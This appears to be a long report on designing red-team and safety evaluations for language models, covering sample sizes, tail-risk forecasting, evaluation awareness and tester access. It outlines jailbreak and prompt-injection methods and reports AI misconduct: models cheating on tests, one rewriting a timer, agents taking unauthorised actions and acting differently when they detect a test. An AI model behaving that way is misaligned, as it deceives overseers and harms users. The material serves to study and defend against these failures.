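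Later measurements suggest the behaviour did improve. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) measured open praise and flattery in the same simulated conversations it used to compare ChatGPT with the API. On a scale with a maximum of 3, GPT-4o averaged 1.66 in ChatGPT and GPT-5 averaged 0.78. These figures cover only the most obvious form of sycophancy, and they can't show which of OpenAI's changes helped.

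OpenAI also wrote new tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot and for signs of delusion or mania. It ran them on a version of GPT-5 from August 2025, which it had released before the tests existed. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that only 51% of that model's answers on emotional reliance and 27% on mental health complied with the company's policies, compared with 87% on an older test about suicidal intent. After an update in October, the two new scores rose to 98% and 93%. The low starting scores overstate the contrast, because OpenAI had built the tests around cases its models handled badly. Still, the company could hardly have improved the model this much on these problems without first testing for them.

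### Whether the gaps are closing

Sycophancy belongs to an area that few people were testing. Rauh and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations published between 2018 and December 2023. They found very few on harms to people's autonomy, such as a chatbot using someone's trust to nudge them into unsafe behaviour. Only four evaluations dealt with audio output, and none with video. Coverage was narrow even on popular subjects. Of 95 evaluations on stereotyping and toxic content, 23% measured bias by how a model linked jobs with men or women. Most evaluations examined only a model's output, not how people used it.

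The gap in media has narrowed since then. *T2VSafetyBench* (2024) tests video generators, *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) combines images with several languages, and *DailySafe* (2026) covers longer conversations that include images. Coverage has also grown for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) examined 40 benchmarks and found that most categories of risk now have at least one. But no benchmark tested whether an agent loses its safety instructions when it condenses a long history to save space.

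There is less progress on unfamiliar risks. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 170 tested only known risks with fixed triggers, while another 33 searched for new forms of those risks. The benchmarks rarely covered harms that fall more heavily on vulnerable groups, though these are well documented elsewhere. According to *Boiling the Frog* (2026), tests that judge single responses are still the most mature, even though manipulation and deception often emerge over a whole conversation.

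Better tests help only if developers use them. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored, from 0 to 3, how detailed reports were on topics such as bias, privacy and sensitive content. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64, and developers' reporting on bias had declined over time. One developer told the researchers that such evaluations often run only if they support adoption of the product, affect business metrics or are legally required. The scores measure what companies publish, and a company may test more than it reports.

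None of these surveys repeats Rauh and colleagues' count, so they can't give an exact trend. It seems most likely that testers now have tools for far more media and tasks, while a chatbot's effect on real people over time remains the least tested area.

### Testers who belong to the group at risk

A team can find harms it would otherwise overlook by recruiting the people they affect. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, tried this in South Korea, where many people look down on graduates of universities outside Seoul. Twenty students and graduates of those universities had 45 minutes to make a commercial chatbot, usually ChatGPT, produce stereotypes about them. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous.

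Participants drew on their own experience when writing attacks. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a certain area wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, and asked the chatbot to write what such a parent would say after an interview. The chatbot's reply insulted the tutor's appearance and confidence, neither of which the prompt had mentioned. Participants also objected to answers that an outsider might have accepted, such as advice that treated discrimination as a fact of life to be overcome through personal effort.

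Participants' distress and negative feelings rose sharply between the start and end of the task, and they came away thinking that others saw their group less favorably. Their individual self-esteem did not measurably change. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One participant said that when the AI spoke, it felt like the whole world speaking. Yet 14 participants wanted more time, and many felt proud to be protecting others.

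The researchers had already turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. They also watched for distress, offered a guided meditation, held a debriefing and gave out contacts for free counselling. A company that skipped these precautions would probably do more harm. The measurements stopped at the end of the task, so they don't show how long the distress lasted.

It is harder to say how much the participants added, because no outsiders attempted the same task. The best evidence comes from earlier research that Kim and colleagues cite, in which members of a targeted group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. This suggests asking members of the group mainly to write scenarios and judge unclear answers. Programs can produce hundreds of variations, and other people can read most of the results. This approach would lose some insight, since participants often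 found their best follow-up questions by noticing what hurt, but fewer people would have to spend hours reading insults about themselves.

### A scope for a homework chatbot

Suppose a company is preparing a homework chatbot for pupils aged 13 to 17. Pupils can type, speak or photograph a worksheet, in English or Spanish, and the chatbot replies in text. The company lists six harms: encouragement of self-harm, sexual content, dangerous instructions, bullying, flattery that leaves mistakes uncorrected, and leaks of personal data. It considers three kinds of pupil (one doing homework, one in distress and one trying to misuse the chatbot) and short and long conversations.

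That makes 6 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 216 combinations. If the team chooses carefully, 18 of them can include every pair of choices at least once, such as Spanish with photographs or bullying with long conversations. Testing only those 18 saves work and still covers everything on the list at least once. But self-harm and a pupil in distress would appear together in only one combination, perhaps a short typed conversation in English. The team should add the other 11 combinations of those two by hand, for a total of 29.

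The omissions below run roughly from the most to the least serious.

| Left out of the plan | What could happen after release |
|---|---|
| Pupils in distress, in long conversations | Over an evening, the chatbot comes to agree with a pupil that life is hopeless |
| Spanish, or a mixture of Spanish and English | A pupil who mentions self-harm in Spanish gets no crisis line |
| Photographs | A pupil gets dangerous instructions by photographing a written request |
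| The finished app | An instruction to be encouraging leads the chatbot to praise wrong answers |
| Generated video | Nothing, because the chatbot can't produce it |

Distress comes first because the harm could be irreversible and could happen even when the pupil isn't trying to get round the model's safeguards. The company shouldn't ask distressed teenagers to do this testing. School counsellors and young adults who remember similar problems could write the scenarios, with the same precautions that Kim and colleagues took.

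The plan should also record what the team left out and why. Yu and colleagues found that only 34% of the benchmarks they reviewed specified which risks they covered. If the company later lets the chatbot generate pictures, whoever approves the change will need to know that nobody has tested that feature.

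## Deciding how many attempts are enough

The homework company now knows what to attack but still has to decide how many times to try. Suppose its team sends 20 prompts in each of the 29 combinations, 580 in all, and sees no harmful output. How much this result should reassure the company depends mostly on how rare a harm it is worried about.

### What a clean result rules out

If a model has a harm rate of p and the prompts are independent, the chance that n prompts in a row produce nothing harmful is (1 − p)^n. The higher the harm rate, the smaller this chance. Statisticians commonly look for the rate at which it drops to 5% and treat any higher rate as ruled out with 95% confidence. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

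p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works for n above about 30, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call it the "rule of three", and it also applies to a drug trial in which no patient has a bad reaction.

AdvBench, a popular benchmark of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model handles all of them safely, the upper bound on its harm rate is about 3/520, or 0.58%. The true rate may be zero, but it could be high enough to cause about 5,800 harmful outputs per million similar requests.

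For the homework chatbot, 580 clean prompts give an upper bound of about 0.52% on the harm rate, but only for the average over all the combinations. The team tried each combination just 20 times, and 20 clean attempts are compatible with a harm rate of up to 14%. Ruling out a 1% rate in every combination separately would take 299 prompts for each, or 8,671 in total.

Choosing a number of tests is harder for large services, because even a rare failure will happen many times. Suppose a model produces a harmful output once in a million requests, and its developer runs 10,000 tests. The developer has a 99% chance of seeing no harmful outputs. If users then send a billion requests, the model will produce about 1,000 of them. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one before release, the developer would have needed about three million tests.

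### How far a result should move belief

Evaluators can also judge a clean result by how much it should change their minds. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compares the possibility that a model's harm rate is worryingly high with the possibility that it is acceptable, which in most of the examples means half as high. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result if the rate is worrying, divided by its probability if the rate is acceptable. Multiplying the odds of a worrying rate before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it.

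Kaur defines the "evidential ceiling" of a test as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds, given a fixed testing budget. For a benchmark, the strongest possible evidence of safety is a clean result, so the ceiling in that direction comes from

Λ = [(1 − p_high)/(1 − p_low)]^n.

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence at all, and a ratio close to zero means it is strong evidence of safety.

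A model with a harm rate of 0.1% has a 59.4% chance of producing no harmful responses to 520 prompts, and a model with a rate of 0.05% has a 77.1% chance. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should still put the chance of the higher one at about 44% after a clean test, so the result barely changes their estimate.

The same 520 prompts work much better for more common harms. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073, and the chance of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. Ruling out a 1% rate at the 5% level takes only 299 prompts without a failure, since 0.99^299 is 4.95%. Of the eight published test sets Kaur checked, seven had enough prompts to do this, but none had the 2,995 needed to rule out a 0.1% rate. The largest had 2,100.

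A single failure can be more informative than a clean result when the harm is rare. If testers are deciding between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one harmful output in 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54, which raises a 50% belief in it to 61%. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, one failure is evidence for the lower rate, because the higher one would have produced about five. One failure that testers can reproduce is also enough to show that the model can produce a certain output at all, a possibility that no number of clean results can rule out.

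How small the ratio needs to be depends on the stakes. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and that the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing. Release then makes sense only if the ratio is 1/100 or less. Reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts for a 1% harm rate, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%. For a rate below about one in 72,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would not halve the odds that the model is unsafe. For harms that may be this rare, Kaur advises requiring other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

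### When a skilled attack is worth thousands of prompts

A better attack is another kind of evidence. The formula works for any attack if p_high instead stands for the probability that the attack succeeds against an unsafe model, and p_low for the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one.

Kaur gives the example of an expert campaign that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable is 10% divided by 90%, or 1/9. A fixed set of prompts distinguishing a 0.1% harm rate from a 0.05% one would need about 4,400 clean results to reach the same ratio. The percentages are invented, so they aren't evidence that real experts are this good, but the example shows why a developer may gain more from improving its attacks than from adding prompts.

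An attack with a high success rate can still be a poor test. Suppose now that the campaign succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of model. This might happen if a tester pastes in a paragraph of dangerous medical advice and asks for a translation, which a scorer could mark as harmful whichever model produced it. A failure then gives a ratio of 10% to 10%, or 1, and a success is equally uninformative. Even a small difference in success rates doesn't help much. At 90% and 85%, five failed campaigns together are weaker evidence of safety than one failure in the earlier example.

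A developer can measure how often an attack works on an unsafe model by trying it on a model known to be unsafe. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. Measuring how often the attack works on an acceptable model is harder, because somebody first has to establish that the model is acceptable.

Trials are also easy to miscount. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adapting each to the previous answer, has completed one trial. A second trial would need a different tester, or at least a new attempt that uses nothing from the first.

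### Forecasting rare failures from the most dangerous prompts

Testers often send each prompt once and record whether the answer was harmful. But a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that gets one safe answer may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests got at least one. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

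Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small chances to predict failures that a test is too small to show. They call the chance that a given prompt produces the harmful behaviour its "elicitation probability". Most of the risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and a service with more users will receive more extreme ones. The method has five steps:

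1. Collect a test set of perhaps 1,000 prompts from the same source as the prompts expected after release.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability, p, of each prompt, for example by sampling many answers.
3. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
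5. Extend the line to the share that matches the expected use, such as one in 100,000, and convert the score there back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values such as record floods. The line means that −ln p for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

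Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking at that pace, it will be about 2.67 for the worst prompt in 10,000 (a probability of about one in 460) and 1.78 for the worst in 100,000 (about one in 60). The developer can therefore expect a fairly effective jailbreak to appear after release, even though its tests may not have produced a single harmful answer.

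Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 prompts for each substance, made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, and compared the forecasts with results from sets up to about 1,000 times larger.

When 900 prompts were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all test sizes and models, 72% were. The typical error was about 100-fold with 100 test prompts and about 20-fold with 1,000. These are averages on a logarithmic scale, so a minority of very bad forecasts must have pulled them up. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because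 they could persuade a developer to release a model too early.

In most of these experiments, the researchers saved computing time by measuring the probability of one particular sentence, such as a statement of a key ingredient, rather than of any useful answer. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled full answers and looked for a key word. The forecasts were right three times out of four about whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

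The forecasts can also help a red team decide how to spend its budget. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between a cheap model that could write many attacks and an expensive one that could write fewer but better attacks. Choosing by forecast was right in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was more often right. When the choice made more than a hundredfold difference, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

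An estimate that is off by a factor of ten is good enough to tell whether a problem will affect ten users or a million, but not if a single failure would be a disaster. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real requests would also mean extrapolating over six orders of magnitude, twice as many as Jones and colleagues covered. They expect the method to work at that scale but haven't shown it.

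### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

Measuring the elicitation probabilities is the most compute-intensive part of this forecast. If a prompt produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, a developer needs about 100,000 answers to see ten harmful ones. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of answers needed by sampling from a version of the model they deliberately made unsafe.

To estimate how often a model gives harmful answers, researchers can sample from a modified version that refuses less often. They first compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests to find a pattern associated with refusing, then partly suppress that pattern. They sample answers from the modified model and have another model judge which are harmful. Because the modified model gives harmful answers too often, they weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original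 model divided by its probability under the modified one. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of answers.

For example, suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe model are harmful, and the real model is 2,000 times less likely to give each of them. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 0.0005, so the weights add up to 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives an estimated probability of one in 10,000 that the real model gives a harmful answer. If the developer had taken 500 answers from the real model instead, there would have been a 95% chance that none were harmful.

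The unsafe version has to stay fairly close to the original model. If it gives harmful answers that the original would almost never give, those answers get tiny weights and the estimate depends on the few samples that happen to have larger ones. Angell and colleagues therefore tried several strengths of suppression, sometimes mixing the two models or switching back to the original partway through an answer, and picked the version that should give the steadiest estimates.

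The method's estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. For rarer outputs the comparison is less certain, because 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to give a reliable estimate to check against.

The method needs access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. Angell and colleagues also tried it only on small models that answered single messages without a separate reasoning stage. For models that outsiders can only send prompts to, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) proposes working in stages. Testers keep the prompts that produced the most extreme behaviour, search for others like them, and repeat. If each stage keeps the top tenth, three stages reach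 behaviour with a probability of one in 1,000. This took as few as 200 trials, including on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the researchers tested only for overlong and repetitive answers, and their artificially generated prompts don't show how often real users would get such answers.

### Prompts that resemble one another

All the sample sizes above assume independent trials, but test sets often contain many versions of the same few prompts. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others, so the tenth adds less information than the first.

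Statisticians correct for correlation between similar prompts by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family. With families of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 520 prompts count as about 274 independent ones, and the upper bound on the harm rate roughly doubles, from 0.58% to 1.1%. With families of 25 and the same correlation, the 520 prompts count as only about 153. Kaur warns that this correction is approximate and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

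Sampling several answers to each prompt raises the same problem. In a 2023 test of Claude 2, Anthropic took five answers to each of 328 prompts. The resulting 1,640 answers amount to far fewer than 1,640 independent trials.

A team should still include paraphrases but count them as related trials. Angell and colleagues had a model reword 309 harmful requests without trying to make them more effective, and the chance of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. They estimated that Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and a 19% chance when asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread".

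### Prompts that don't resemble real use

A clean result applies only to requests like the ones in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and a second benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. By two measures of wording and meaning, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. Some difference is expected, because the benchmark prompts are meant to imitate attackers and the real requests came from ordinary use. For the same reason, the comparison can't show how well the benchmarks represent real attacks. But it does mean that neither a bound nor an attack success rate calculated from AdvBench is a harm rate for ordinary customers.

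OpenAI has tried to solve this problem by testing new models on old conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations from users who allowed this use of their data, removed identifying details, and cut each conversation off after a user message. The new model then wrote the next reply, and another model checked it for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total.

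The predicted rates were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the rates after release. In the worst error for GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that the model would use its web browser as a calculator, while presenting this as a search, 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. Overall, the method did no better for GPT-5.4 than assuming that it would misbehave as often as the previous model. But the method was more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

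Outside testers can do something similar with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent private data.

Tests that use realistic prompts can still miss rare harms. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the method's limit at about one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of one million. Developers still need attackers to search deliberately for failures that rare.

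### Models that behave differently when tested

Even a million clean trials would offer little reassurance if the model behaved well only during tests, and models can often recognise tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from traditional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed conversations.

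Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in real use, on tasks where an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle. All six behaved less safely in the tests. Telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was meant to measure changed the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving them in opposite directions.

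Other evidence suggests that models behave better during tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls it tentative. The added sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's.

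Developers don't yet report enough to correct for the effect of a model's awareness that it is being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in 43% of Anthropic's automated behaviour audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's analysis linked this awareness to a choice the model made. Anthropic said little or nothing about how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look safer or less safe. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model remarked on the tests so often.

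If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, running more of the same tests can't correct the results, because every trial would share the same bias. A developer would do better to replay real conversations, or to run some tests both with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the results.

### Sample sizes for three harm rates

A team can use the table below to set a minimum number of attempts before it starts testing. To choose the harm rate it needs to rule out, it should divide the number of harmful outputs it could accept by the number of requests it expects. Ruling out the pharmacy chatbot's harm rate of 0.01%, for instance, takes 29,956 clean trials, about as many requests as its customers would send in the first 14 hours.

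If the team finds a harmful output and the developer retrains the model, the count has to start again, because the earlier trials tested a different model. If the team keeps the model as it is and accepts one failure, it needs more trials to support the same bound.

| | Harm rate of 1% | Harm rate of 0.1% | Harm rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs expected in a million requests | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
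| Clean trials needed to rule out this rate with 95% confidence | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The same, with prompts in families of ten and a correlation of 0.1 | about 570 | about 5,700 | about 57,000 |
| Trials needed for the same confidence if one is harmful | about 470 | about 4,700 | about 47,000 |
| Clean trials needed to cut the odds of this rate, against half of it, by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
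| The same, by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

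## Choosing who tests, with what access and for how long

The pharmacy chatbot needs 29,956 trials, which a program can run but a person can't. A skilled attacker may still learn more from a hundred well-chosen prompts. The number of attempts means little until the developer decides who will make them, which version of the model they will attack and for how many days.

### Five kinds of tester

Large developers usually combine several kinds of tester, because each tends to miss different things.

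| | Finds well | May miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Flaws that only someone who knows the product would look for | Anything that colleagues also take for granted | Salaries |
| Hired specialists | Dangerous or wrong answers that a layperson would accept | Attacks outside their field | Fees, and few people qualify |
| Crowd | Tricks that nobody at the company had thought of | Flaws that take days of patient work | Bounties, and time spent checking reports |
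| Government institute | Ways for criminals or terrorists to get past the safeguards | Everyday harms to ordinary users | Early access and staff time |
| Automated attackers | Thousands of variations, and how often each one works | Harms that a program can't recognise | Computing time, and people to check the scores |

Microsoft formed its in-house AI red team in 2018. Between 2021 and October 2024 the team ran more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, and Bullwinkel and colleagues report that testing everything by hand had become impractical. The team therefore wrote PyRIT, a free program that encodes prompts in various ways, runs known multi-message jailbreaks and scores the answers. PyRIT can also send the same prompt many times, which helps the team estimate how often a failure occurs.

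The automatic scoring works well for simple judgements, such as whether an answer contains hate speech. It is less reliable for medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, so the team has asked specialists to judge answers in those fields. People also decide which risks to pursue and design the attacks that combine several weaknesses. In one operation, testers wrote their prompts by hand. They used a less common language to discover a product's internal functions, then planted hidden instructions that made the model write a script to run those functions. They used the script to extract private user data.

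Microsoft also relies on people to judge how an answer would affect the reader. Its testers have played users who had lost a loved one or intended to harm themselves, and the company is working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for judging the replies. For the homework chatbot, a school counsellor should read at least a sample of the answers to pupils in distress.

People and programs also discover different attacks. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) notes that human testers often miss strange-looking prompts that programs with access to a model's parameters can find. People have devised tricks that programs don't readily find, such as putting a request in the past tense or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. In the paper's tests of more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models,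 attacks succeeded far less often once the target was more capable than the attacker, so a tester weaker than the model may miss what a stronger one finds.

Companies usually recruit crowds through a bounty programme, which pays outsiders for the flaws they report. This can be cheap; Guo and colleagues, for example, offered $510 bounties. The most valuable find is often a universal jailbreak, which works across a range of harmful requests.

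Hours of testing by a crowd are hard to compare with hours of testing by experts. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, participants in its bounty programme spent over 1,000 hours testing the model without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, made progress towards one in what Anthropic calls a "brief initial testing window". Three weeks after the release, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) stated that nobody had yet found one. Still, the contrast suggests that an hour of the institute's testing was more productive than an hour of the crowd's.

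The same caution applies to a result cited by the think tank CNAS (2026), in which testers made 198,000 attempts to get past Anthropic's defences in about 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. That is almost two attempts a minute, so many were probably quick variations on one another, which are weaker evidence than independent trials.

The UK institute has studied more than 30 leading systems, so it can try an attack that worked on one company's model against another's. But it depends on developers for early access. In September 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Two weeks later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute might not get OpenAI's new models either.

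The US government seems to have had more influence. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request so that its capabilities could be assessed, then released it to the public in July. A small company such as the maker of the homework chatbot will probably never attract an institute's attention and should plan its testing without one.

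### Earlier versions and final versions

Outside testers often receive an earlier version of the model because the developer is still training it. They can report problems while there is time to fix them, but their results may not hold for the released version. A former OpenAI employee has called testing earlier versions bad practice, while OpenAI says they are almost identical to the final models.

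Even small late changes can matter when they affect the safeguards. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how well the final set worked. A developer should therefore give testers an early version to look for flaws and a few days to attack the final one.

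OpenAI has promised outside groups even earlier access, during training, but it named no partner and set no terms, so it is hard to tell how much will change (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*).

### With and without safeguards

A tester who receives only the protected model can learn how hard its safeguards are to bypass, but may not learn what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. To let testers measure that, developers supply a "helpful-only" version, trained to answer any request. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that organisations testing for cybersecurity and biological risks received models both with and without safeguards.

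OpenAI also gave a helpful-only model to a panel of specialists before releasing GPT-5. The specialists worked through their own biology scenarios from start to finish and scored how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. OpenAI distinguishes this from red-teaming because the panel was assessing the model's abilities rather than attacking its safeguards. But a red team needs this information too, because a jailbreak that produces a vague summary is much less serious than one that would get a beginner through a difficult step.

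Models without safeguards need careful containment. Ticong reported that when the UK institute tested agents with internet access and without the developers' cybersecurity safeguards, it recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Testing capable agents can itself cause harm. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI models under test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

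### Access to the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers who can read it may notice things the answer hides. OpenAI gave several organisations this access so they could look for scheming and "sandbagging", which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

In June 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR (2026) received both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version without safeguards, along with access to the model's unedited reasoning. It wanted to estimate the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that Sol could complete half the time. But Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure reliable. A tester who saw only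 the final scores could easily have reported the higher one.

Access to the model alone also has limits. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared incidents of Sol's misbehaviour, since the company would probably notice worse behaviour too. But if a later model misbehaved less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. Testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to check for this, and ordinary pre-release testing doesn't provide that access.

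Outsiders sometimes lack the computing resources to run a test. When OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download, it retrained a copy to see how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. OpenAI asked outside experts to spend several weeks reviewing the method rather than repeating the work, and changed the final process in response to their comments. Such a review can catch a badly designed test, but the reviewers still depend on the developer to run the test properly.

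### What testers may publish

External testers for OpenAI sign confidentiality agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish. It offers them payment, which never depends on the results. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the organisation accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it free use of their models.

METR says OpenAI's review of the Sol evaluation did not change METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information, and METR warns the public against treating the evaluation as formal oversight. Such a right matters most when testers find something alarming, because the developer then has the strongest reason to use it. A developer that wants outsiders to trust a favourable result should agree in advance that testers may publish an unfavourable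 one, after removing technical secrets.

### How long testers have had

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 underwent six months of testing before its 2023 release, while testers had only days for the newer o3. People involved described the newer tests as less thorough and short of resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week and that one called this "reckless".

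Windows Central reported that, according to a person familiar with the GPT-4 tests, testers found some of the model's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. Testers given only a week would presumably have missed them.

A few days after the Financial Times story, METR published its own evaluation of o3. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* quotes METR as saying it did the work "in a relatively short time" and with only simple software that let the model act as an agent. METR expected that more effort would have drawn out higher performance. It had spent three weeks on the evaluation, so testers evidently got different amounts of time. The Decoder reported that METR caught o3 gaming its tests in about 1–2% of cases during those weeks, once by rewriting the timer that measured its speed.

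OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation does save time, since a program can repeat in an afternoon what once took a team weeks. But Microsoft's experience suggests that it saves much less time on specialist judgement and on inventing new attacks, which are what a shorter schedule is most likely to cut.

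Disclosed testing periods have mostly stayed short since then. The table draws mainly on a list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled in 2026 with an AI model's help and checked parts of by hand. Most entries quote developers' system cards or testers' own reports. Some of these testers measured abilities rather than attacking safeguards.

| Model | Tester | Disclosed time before release |
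|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | Eight days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | Three working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | Eight days |
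| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | "Brief", with no figure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | Not disclosed |

All the disclosed testing periods are shorter than the 20 working days that a European code of practice describes as appropriate for most such tests. No public figures appear to exist for the leading models of autumn 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

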